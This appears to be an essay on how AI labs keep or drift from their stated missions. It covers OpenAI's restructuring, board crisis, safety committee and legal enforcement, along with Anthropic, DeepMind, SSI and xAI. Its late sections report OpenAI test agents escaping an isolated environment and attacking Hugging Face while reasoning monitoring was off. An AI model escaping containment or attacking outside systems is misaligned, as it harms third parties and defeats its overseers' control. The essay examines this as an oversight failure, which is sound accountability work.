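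DeepMind still did what it had promised with the technology after losing its independence. A few months after the talks failed, it released a free set of hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, which biologists worldwide use. Google's money and computers helped make that possible. The failed talks were about who would be in charge of AGI, and nobody can judge how much that matters until Google and Hassabis disagree about a system that powerful.

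### Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Safe Superintelligence is the only one of these labs with a mission that a company could finish outright. Ilya Sutskever and his partners planned to sell nothing until they had built their one product, so that commercial pressure wouldn't distract them. By April 2025, investors valued the company at $32 billion. His partner Daniel Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

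The shares investors bought can be worth $32 billion only if the company earns money after completing its mission, but it has published no plan for that period. It also hasn't named anyone outside the company to judge whether its superintelligence is safe, so its directors would decide whether they had succeeded at a time when a favorable answer would be worth the most.

Sutskever had already begun to loosen the plan by November 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see its abilities and prepare. He may well be right, and Altman reached a similar view about OpenAI. But a company that releases products on the way to superintelligence has customers to keep, and starts to resemble the labs Sutskever's company was meant to differ from.

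Elon Musk's xAI shows that a legal purpose can mean little when one person controls the company. Musk set it up in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, with a mission to understand the universe. It had given up that status by May 2024, but the public learned of this only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. In between, Musk had merged xAI with his social network, X. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business in February 2026.

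None of this broke a promise about AGI, because xAI had never made one like OpenAI's. For much of that time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. The episode is awkward for him, but it doesn't weaken the case against OpenAI. The lesson for other labs is that a company can keep its mission while ending its legal duty to the public, as xAI did, and someone who followed only its public statements would miss the change.

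### Whose mission can end, and who would decide

| Lab | Can its mission end? | Who would decide? | What is due to follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not clearly, because nobody has defined enough benefit | Its directors, whom the OpenAI Foundation appoints | No plan for its own success; a promise to help a safer rival that gets close first |
| Anthropic | Hardly, because advanced AI will always need maintenance | Its directors, most of whom the trust can choose | The same purpose and the same balancing of interests |
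| Google DeepMind | The original first half could, by "solving intelligence" | Reportedly an ethics board, but in practice probably Google | Using AI to solve other problems |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes, by building its one product | Sutskever and his fellow directors | Nothing the company has published |
| xAI | No, in any foreseeable future | Musk, through SpaceX | Nothing beyond the search for understanding |

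Because Anthropic's mission can't end, its leaders can't declare it accomplished and release themselves from their duties, and they have no reason to argue about whether a model is AGI. The disadvantage is that no event obliges them to ask whether the company should still be doing what it does. Safe Superintelligence would have to ask that question at least once, though its directors have set out no guidance for answering it.

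OpenAI and Anthropic have also made nearly opposite promises about the race. OpenAI's Charter commitment applies when a careful rival is ahead, while the condition Anthropic adopted in February 2026 applies when Anthropic is ahead. Both promises would apply if Anthropic had a six-month lead, its leaders saw a significant risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI considered Anthropic safety-conscious and close to AGI. The two companies would then slow the race together. If OpenAI had the lead, neither promise would apply. If the companies were level, as they seem to have been for much of 2026, each could reasonably say that its condition had not been met.

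## How do staff, investors and rivals affect whether a lab keeps its mission?

At each of these labs, a few directors or a single owner would decide whether to slow down or stop. But they need employees to stay and investors to keep funding them, and they have to decide while rivals keep working. OpenAI's directors learned how much these pressures matter in November 2023, when they used their greatest power, firing the chief executive, and reversed the decision within five days.

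### The OpenAI board crisis

On November 17, 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One was Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders who owned no shares in OpenAI. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and got little warning.

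Three days later, Microsoft announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research team there. In an open letter, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and apologized for his part in the removal. Altman was back by November 22, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed on the board.

According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That was literally correct, because OpenAI's purpose was AGI that benefits humanity, which didn't require OpenAI to survive. The employees wanted to keep working together under the same leader, at Microsoft if necessary. Their mass resignation would have finished OpenAI, so they weren't exactly choosing its survival over the mission. If the directors had held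 out, they would have had legal control of a nearly empty company while the same people built the same systems for an owner with no such mission. By then, giving in was probably better for the mission too, whatever one thinks of the original decision.

Money was one reason employees signed. They held rights to a portion of OpenAI's future profits, and many were about to sell some of them to investors led by Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. But employees had other reasons to sign. The directors had barely explained their decision, even to executives. Toner said later that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Once most of their colleagues had signed, refusing would also have taken courage. Because 97% of employees signed, comparing those who had a lot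 of money at stake with those who had little would show little about how much money influenced them.

The crisis is also an imperfect test of the mission, because the directors never said they had removed Altman over safety. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for the last few days of the crisis, denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the cause. According to Toner, Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety procedures. A law firm that the new board hired concluded in 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". If Toner is right, the mission was at stake indirectly, because directors can't judge whether AGI is safe if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. Whatever the cause, any later board that wants to overrule its chief executive will need the support of much of the staff beforehand.

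### Leaving over safety

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led the team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team. Leike's complaint about computing power is more informative than his complaint about priorities, because how a company divides resources among its teams shows the goals it actually pursues.

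The same month, the public learned that people leaving OpenAI had to promise not to criticize it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement, but because of it, outsiders can't tell how many earlier employees left over safety and kept quiet.

The departures of 2026 were much more public. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before to join METR, an outside evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold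 AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

Two of Coxon's colleagues who stayed backed up parts of his account, which matters because people who quit in protest may exaggerate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors keep the companies building AI.

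David Robinson, who left OpenAI in early October, had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted labs to work as carefully as nuclear plants do. The problem he described is nearly the opposite of Merton's, in which officials follow procedures too faithfully. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

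It is hard to say how much these departures changed. Within a week of Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace, and Altman had told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work. By early October, OpenAI had also delayed a model release over safety concerns, as KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported. The timing suggests that a public exit can have some effect, but both companies were already dealing with their models' break-ins, and Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind.

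### Should people who care about safety stay?

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough. He admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he suspects others are doing the same. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that stays under human control, and he says it needs people who leave these companies.

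In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described the main risk of advising worried staff to quit. When an organization gets worse, the members who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are also the ones who would have complained most effectively from inside. If everyone who shared Hubinger's fears left Anthropic, his successor might worry less, and the company would lose people it needs to make its models safer. Anthropic could move dozens of technical staff to safety and security in November only because they still worked there. Hubinger's warnings may also be more persuasive from inside, since a company can't easily dismiss its own head of alignment science as a disgruntled former employee.

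But staying helps only if people use their position. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. In July 2026, by contrast, more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI research.

That letter had much less force than the one in 2023. OpenAI alone had about 4,500 employees by then, so the signatories were a minority, and they didn't threaten to leave. The employees who supported Altman in 2023 made a demand the directors could meet in a day, had another employer waiting, and stood to gain financially if they won. Employees who want a slowdown are asking for something that could lower the value of their own shares and that no single company can fully grant.

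Where staff go when they leave a lab also matters. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which may be more careful than OpenAI but also added two competitors to the race. Benton's move to an outside evaluator didn't add a competitor.

### Can staff still hold a lab back when AI does the work?

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI already produced most of the code at major AI companies. If AI also takes over more of the research, employees may lose much of the power they had in 2023. The 25 people who didn't sign the OpenAI letter could not have run the company alone, but with enough capable AI agents, a group that small might be able to keep the products running and perhaps train the next model.

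But writing code is only part of the job, and the weaknesses Epoch AI found suggest that labs still depend on people to choose research directions and notice mistakes. Automation could make the few people who do this work harder to replace while other staff lose influence. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, so power might shift to people who want to slow down. But senior employees are also likely to own the most stock, which may make them less willing to do so. Nobody has good data on which effect is stronger.

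A lab with fewer people would also have fewer who see what happens inside it. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. A public resignation can still be powerful, as Coxon's was, even when the person who resigns is easy to replace, but someone has to know what is happening to report it.

### What investors can ask for

Investors helped bring about OpenAI's restructuring without needing board seats. Ebrahim explains that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company became a more ordinary business without the profit cap. OpenAI's directors still had to approve the change, but refusing would have left the company with a large debt while it was losing money. Two months after the conversion, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

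Each funding round has also reduced the OpenAI Foundation's stake, which fell from 26% to about 22.5% in 2026. The Foundation keeps formal control because it can still appoint the directors, but it has a smaller share of the wealth it is supposed to use for everyone's benefit.

OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to list its shares on a stock exchange. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* describes the listing as a way to raise more cash for the business as the AI race quickened. OpenAI hadn't decided on a date, and Wehner's (2026) *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* reports that the company also saw benefits in staying private.

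In September, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, telling *Fortune* that it would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". He said OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so that it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). But the company had been considering a delay for months, for commercial reasons. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Safety may well have become an additional reason by September, but OpenAI would probably have waited anyway, so the delay is weak evidence that it gave anything up for safety.

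OpenAI has had to keep raising money privately, and that has become harder. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December 1 it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. It had not completed the smaller round by then, and it now expects to go public in the first half of 2027.

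Leaving the race would be very expensive for a company in that position. Its valuation depends on what investors expect it to earn years from now, and OpenAI has pitched itself to them as one of the leaders. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April 2026, after Anthropic announced a more powerful model, OpenAI told investors in a note that its computing capacity gave it a key advantage over Anthropic. If OpenAI then honored its promise to stop competing and help Anthropic, it would give up the advantage those investors had paid for. It could lose the money it needs for computing before it had agreed on how to help.

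Even a listed company can make a small sacrifice much more easily than a large one. Anthropic, whose founders' special shares protect them from investors, announced its six-week training delay soon after listing. A listing can also help outsiders hold a company to its mission, because the company has to publish details it could otherwise keep private. Anthropic's trust agreement became public that way. Employees who can sell their shares on an exchange may also find it easier to resign, since they don't have to wait for the company to arrange a sale.

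### The argument for staying at the frontier

People usually defend a careful lab that builds dangerous technology by arguing that somebody will build it soon regardless, so if the lab withdrew, it would leave the work to people who care less about safety. They argue that a careful lab near the front can study the most capable models, show that safety measures are practical and advise governments with some authority. Anthropic made a version of this case in its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), arguing that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers would need access to such systems to work on those problems.

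Anthropic's early behavior fits that argument fairly well, since it was willing to let another company go first. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, when the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

The objection is that the same argument can justify almost any pace. If a careful lab is a month behind, it should hurry to regain its influence. If it is level with its rivals, it can't risk slowing down, and if it is a month ahead, it should protect its lead from someone less careful. Each lab can make this argument about the others. Bengio complains that every American company thinks it must get there first because only it will use the technology morally, and that all of them say the same about China. Coxon calls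 accepting the race a "hubristic gamble" that would require extraordinary confidence that there is no better option.

AI companies' leaders are probably sincere when they warn of danger, though cynics call the warnings a sales pitch. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that these leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that academics with nothing to sell are just as worried. But Bengio said at a summit in Copenhagen that even companies "led by people with goodwill" race because they would otherwise disappear, according to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*. If he is right, a lab that wants to make AI safe puts off safety work so that it can survive, which is goal displacement without anyone acting in bad faith.

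Anthropic's six-week delay shows that its leaders don't take the argument to its extreme. The argument would limit them more if they said how large a lead is enough, and how far behind the company could fall and still do useful safety research. A lab six months behind the leader could study models about as good as the world's best were six months earlier. It would have less money and less standing with governments, but staying near the frontier, unlike staying in front, doesn't require a lab to match every rival's pace.

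### When growth counts as progress

A mission to guide the world through the arrival of powerful AI is partly a mission to have influence. Almost anything that makes the lab bigger will seem to serve that mission, because more revenue pays for better models, and better models get the attention of governments. OpenAI's mission of benefiting everyone can work the same way, because each new user can be counted as another person who benefits.

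Suppose a lab grows from 1,000 employees, 200 of them working on safety, to 5,000, with 500 on safety. Its leaders could truthfully say that growth had more than doubled the safety staff. But the share of employees working on safety would have fallen from 20% to 10%, while the models became more capable and harder to control. To judge whether growth had served the mission, an outsider would need to know how the lab had used its extra influence. A law passed with its support, or a safety method adopted by competitors, would be better evidence than the size of the safety team.

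The journalist Karen Hao thinks the vagueness of OpenAI's mission is a large part of how the company became powerful. In *Empire of AI* (2025), she argues that the mission may have begun as sincere idealism but became a formula for gathering resources. A grand purpose attracts talented people and helps a company raise money and overcome objections. Because the purpose is so vague, she writes, leaders can keep reinterpreting it to suit their next plans. The 2023 crisis offers some support for this view. The directors thought the mission might permit the company's destruction, while the employees accused them of having "undermined our mission and company". Both sides could appeal to the same mission statement, and the employees won because they had more people and money behind them.

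The best reply to Hao is that a vague mission lets a lab adapt as it learns. In 2015, OpenAI's founders didn't know that language models would become so important or cost so much to build. They expected to share most of their research. If their mission had required them to publish everything, OpenAI would now have to publish a model that can break into well-protected computer systems.

But publishing less research, adding a for-profit company and removing the profit cap all made it easier for OpenAI to compete or raise capital, though there may also have been good reasons for them. If OpenAI had been reinterpreting its mission mainly in response to what it learned, some of the changes should have left it with less money or influence. The clearest exception was the 2018 promise to stop competing with a safer rival, which Altman left out of the company's new principles in 2026.

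## Who can enforce a lab's stated purpose, and has anyone done so?

In the United States, the right to sue a lab for abandoning its mission belongs mainly to state attorneys general if the lab is a charity, and to its larger stockholders if it is a public benefit corporation. Employees can quit and customers can go elsewhere, but neither group can usually sue. OpenAI is subject to both sets of rules because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls its public benefit corporation.

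### When a charity's purpose ends

Long before AI labs existed, courts developed a rule for money left over when a charity completes its mission. The rule, called cy près from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible", lets a judge redirect the money to a similar purpose if the original one has become impossible or impractical. Traditionally, the judge must first find that the donor wanted to do good in general, not just to support that one project. Otherwise the money may go back to the donor's family.

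The leading American case, *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), concerned the will of Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861. He left $10,000 to trustees who were to create "a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery", and another $2,000 to help people who had escaped from slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery before the trustees had received the money, and Jackson's heirs claimed it. The highest court in Massachusetts rejected their claim, reasoning that Jackson had wanted to help Black Americans as well as to defeat slavery, so the purpose of his gift had partly survived.

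The trustees, including William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, couldn't agree on a new use. Garrison and Phillips had already fought over whether to close the American Anti-Slavery Society. Garrison wanted to pay for the education of freed people, while Phillips preferred to support the society's newspaper, which was campaigning for Black men to have the vote. The court sent the larger sum to a commission that ran schools for freed people in the South, and the smaller to poor Black residents in and around Boston. Phillips's choice was arguably closer to what Jackson had asked for, since a newspaper does more than a school to shape public sentiment, so a judge who looks for the nearest purpose still has a good deal of freedom.

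Jackson had also left money to campaign for women's right to vote. The court wouldn't protect that gift, because it didn't regard changing the law as a charitable purpose.

Under the rule, the OpenAI Foundation's directors couldn't divide its stake among the company's investors even if everyone agreed that AGI had benefited all of humanity. It would also be hard to persuade a judge that such an open-ended mission was finished. The directors are more likely to want a different purpose while the original one is still possible, and courts can be strict about that. In 1977 a California appeals court stopped the charity that owned Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles from leasing out the hospital and spending the rent on neighborhood clinics. The charity's articles committed it to running a hospital, and it could still run one, even though the clinics may well have been a better use of the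 money. The Foundation might face the same objection if it gave up overseeing AI to concentrate on medical research.

Cy près applies only to a charity's property. A judge could use it to decide who receives the Foundation's grants, but not how the company trains its next model. Someone also has to bring the case, and states leave that mostly to their attorneys general because a charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous to name. Delaware's attorney general is elected by the voters of a state of about a million people. When the Delaware Department of Justice approved the restructuring, it noted that the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

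### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013 so that directors could pursue a public purpose without shareholders suing them for neglecting profit. The law protects directors who want to sacrifice profit much more effectively than it forces reluctant ones to do so.

When directors balance profit against the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects, a court will accept their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and didn't choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. If a lab's directors read a worrying safety report, discussed it for an afternoon, and released the model anyway because they thought its benefits to patients outweighed the danger, a court would almost certainly let the decision stand. Since 2020 the statute has specified that owning company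 stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

The public can't sue over how directors balance profit against public benefit, because directors owe no duty to people who merely stand to benefit. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue. At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% would be about $17 billion. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing in November therefore made it far easier to challenge the company's directors over its public benefit, since about 24,000 shares would be enough at the offering price. Most people with that much stock want its price to rise, but a foundation or a group of worried employees could in principle meet the threshold. Anyone who sued would still have to show that the directors' decision was close to irrational, and such suits have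 been very rare.

Delaware's statute requires a public benefit corporation to give its stockholders a statement every two years. Claims Journal (2026) incorrectly reported that such a corporation must issue a yearly report to its shareholders and the public. OpenAI's agreement with California does require it to report publicly each year.

A company can also change its purpose more easily than it once could. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote of the shares to drop or rewrite a public benefit, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough once the board approves the change. A controlling shareholder can therefore remove the purpose meant to restrain it, much as xAI gave up its public benefit status under Nevada's version of the law. OpenAI has more protection because its Foundation must approve any change to the company's public benefit.

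### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring. They used that threat to obtain 20 commitments, which California recorded in a memorandum and Delaware in a statement of no objection. Under the plan OpenAI first announced in December 2024, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business and become a separate charity for health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain noted that under that plan only shareholders could have acted if the company grossly disregarded the mission.

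The most important commitment requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. If a release would earn $5 billion but had failed two safety tests, a director could not count the money as a reason to approve it. The ordinary balancing duty applies to other issues, so the directors could weigh profit when deciding, for example, whether to lobby against a safety law. Not For Private Gain criticizes that gap.

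The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, has a right to approve the company's actions on safety. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, a contract between the nonprofit and the company must secure this right. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when a model has passed OpenAI's own tests. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

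On paper, the memorandum also prevents the company from weakening the Foundation's oversight by withholding resources. The Foundation can ask for staff, research and AI models without paying for them, and if the two sides disagree about what it reasonably needs, the Foundation's board makes the final decision.

The Foundation's control has two weak points. First, it depends on a special class of shares, Class N, which the Foundation's own directors may decide to give up, though they would have to notify California before consenting to a change of control. Second, other stockholders can dismiss the company's directors with a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. With the Foundation holding about 22.5% of the stock, that would take roughly 86% of the remaining shares if every share has one vote. Investors are unlikely to agree that widely very often, but they might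 if a director kept blocking profitable releases.

Hardly any of this depends on AGI. The term appears in the memorandum mainly in passing, for instance where OpenAI promises to keep protecting teenagers from the risks of "AI and of AGI".

| Duty or right | When it applies | What AGI's arrival would change |
|---|---|---|
| Considering only the mission on safety and security | Now | Nothing |
| The SSC's power to halt releases | Now | Nothing |
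| The Foundation's power to appoint directors | While it holds Class N shares | Nothing |
| A public report at least once a year | Now | Nothing, though the report must show progress on a mission about AGI |
| Stopping to help a safer rival, under the OpenAI Charter | When a rival comes close to AGI first | The race it was meant to prevent would be over |
| The nonprofit's right to govern AGI itself | Ended in October 2025 | Nothing now |

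The attorneys general were wise to write the duties this way, because when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, nobody had to work out whether the SSC had gained or lost powers. But the last row shows a real loss. OpenAI had once promised that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", so the Nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. The Foundation can still stop a particular release on safety grounds, but it has no general right to decide what AGI is for.

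### Has the safety committee used its powers?

*The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)* quoted a critic named Weissman the day after the restructuring. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The best evidence against him is the testimony that the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, gave the following May in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody at the company had resisted.

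The committee can slow OpenAI down and has done so twice, but how much that matters depends on which models it delayed, for how long and why, and nobody has published those details. The committee had its powers by September 2024, so both delays might have come before the restructuring. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything that hurt the business. Accepting a three-month delay while Anthropic was taking customers would be much better evidence of respect than accepting a week's delay to a minor model.

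Not For Private Gain also questions whether the committee has enough help. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign of staff assigned to them. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and had no chief executive by September. The company has broken the memorandum if it refused a request from the committee for staff, but the committee may never have asked, which would mean it has not used one of its strongest rights.

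Trial testimony from the Foundation's chairman, Bret Taylor, gives another reason for doubt. When asked about staff for AI safety research, he said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The attorneys general left the nonprofit in charge of overseeing safety, and one would expect its chairman to have mentioned that. But the question was about research, so he may have meant only that the nonprofit doesn't run experiments.

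### Overlapping boards and a new director

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the Foundation who didn't also sit on the company's board. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to find a second. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He had led research at OpenAI on making AI follow human intentions and later worked on AI safety for the US government.

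*OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggests the company wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face incident. Both may be true, but he was still a strong choice, because few people are better able to tell whether a safety report has left something out. His vote alone can't change much, because nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards. As Foundation directors, those nine decide whether to replace the company's directors, including themselves.

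OpenAI must train these directors every year on the difference between their two roles. Training can help a director who is confused about which duty applies, but not one whose other interests align with the company's. *OpenAI Report Card* lists several such interests, drawn largely from evidence in Musk's case. About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras while Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned Cerebras shares. David Vélez and Robin Vince, two bankers who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large OpenAI customers.

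The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company can meet the requirement fairly easily. Vélez and Vince probably don't depend on OpenAI for their living, but they have reasons to want its newest models soon, even though directors are supposed to consider only the mission.

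The Foundation has a similar problem, because its warrant gives it extra shares only if the share price rises enough. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the nonprofit favor speed when caution would be better for the public.

When critics raised some of these concerns in a petition before the restructuring, OpenAI told California in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the company did not answer questions about how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

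### The missing report and the weaker safety framework

Not For Private Gain reviewed all 20 commitments in September 2026. It found OpenAI compliant on five and possibly in breach of three, including the duty to consider only the mission. It classed eight as "presumed compliant" because there was no sign of a breach and little public information either way. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The eight presumptions are the most useful part of the count because they show how little an outsider can check. The group opposed the restructuring, though it is fairly careful.

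The yearly report on the mission should help with that, but there was still no sign of the first one in early December, more than a month after the restructuring's anniversary. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" without giving a date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year. That would be a weak argument, because OpenAI chose the date of the restructuring and had twelve months to prepare.

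In May 2026, OpenAI supplemented its voluntary Preparedness Framework with a second safety policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 law and with European rules. Under SB 53, the largest AI developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents and found the newer one weaker. The Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of ability until it has adequate safeguards, and it covers models the company uses only internally. The newer framework has no rule about stopping development and mostly covers models released to outsiders.

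A company has an incentive to promise less in the document a state can enforce. It may also be following reasonable legal advice not to turn an aspiration into a legal duty. Whatever the reason, OpenAI can break its stricter policy without violating SB 53.

Even the weaker commitments may be going unmet. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments and hadn't done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

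OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so it still described the company's old structure. The framework also committed OpenAI to writing safeguards for critical abilities before any model reached them, but Astra reached the critical level in cybersecurity before OpenAI had written them. On August 18, after Astra had reached that level, OpenAI announced that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

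### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI learned that the agents were responsible about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The question for the restructuring agreements is whether the people responsible for oversight knew enough to intervene.

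OpenAI's employees had several warnings. On June 27 they linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company repaired it and resumed testing on July 7. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning wasn't running on these tests. Whether to stop, resume or monitor the tests were all safety decisions, so stockholders' interests should have played no part in them.

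These decisions don't show that OpenAI's directors broke their duty to consider only the mission. That duty applies to directors, and engineers seem to have made the decisions without asking the directors. An engineer can also misjudge a danger without thinking about profit. Showing a breach would require evidence that the directors knew of the warnings and let the tests continue to save time or money.

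The incident exposed a weakness in how the agreements are written. The SSC chair is entitled to whatever information the company's directors receive, but if managers don't tell the directors about a warning, nobody has to tell the chair either. The committee's clearest power, halting a release, was also no use because the agents escaped during testing. The SSC could have required better monitoring of tests under its wider authority over model development, but only if it had known there was a problem. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew.

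OpenAI then assigned the SSC to oversee the investigation. That is a proper job for the committee, but it means the committee is partly reviewing its own performance. In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a short one of their own. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organizations would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. If these organizations can report their findings directly to the SSC, its members will depend less on what managers choose to tell them.

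### Why Musk lost

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and sued its leaders in 2024, claiming that they had broken a charitable trust by using his donations to build a business. American courts don't usually let donors enforce a charity's purpose. Musk also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in the suit. Bonta had the clearest right of any official to enforce OpenAI's purpose and was pursuing his own negotiations. He asked the judge to remove him from the suit, arguing that a federal court had no jurisdiction over him and that Musk had no valid claim against him, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025).

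Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. In May an advisory jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. He had three years to file a claim for breach of charitable trust, and he filed in August 2024, so the jury had to decide whether he knew, or should have known, about the alleged harm by August 2021. By then OpenAI had run a for-profit subsidiary for more than two years and had taken money from Microsoft.

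The decision didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. OpenAI can fairly say it won, but no court has found that its conduct was consistent with the mission.

Musk's defeat also shows why mission drift is hard to challenge in court. When an organization changes gradually, a critic who sues after the first small step will struggle to prove harm, but one who waits until the harm is plain may miss a deadline that ran from that step. Attorneys general have more time. California's, for example, has ten years to bring many cases about charitable assets.

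### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. He sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both the company and the Foundation that was supposed to oversee it.

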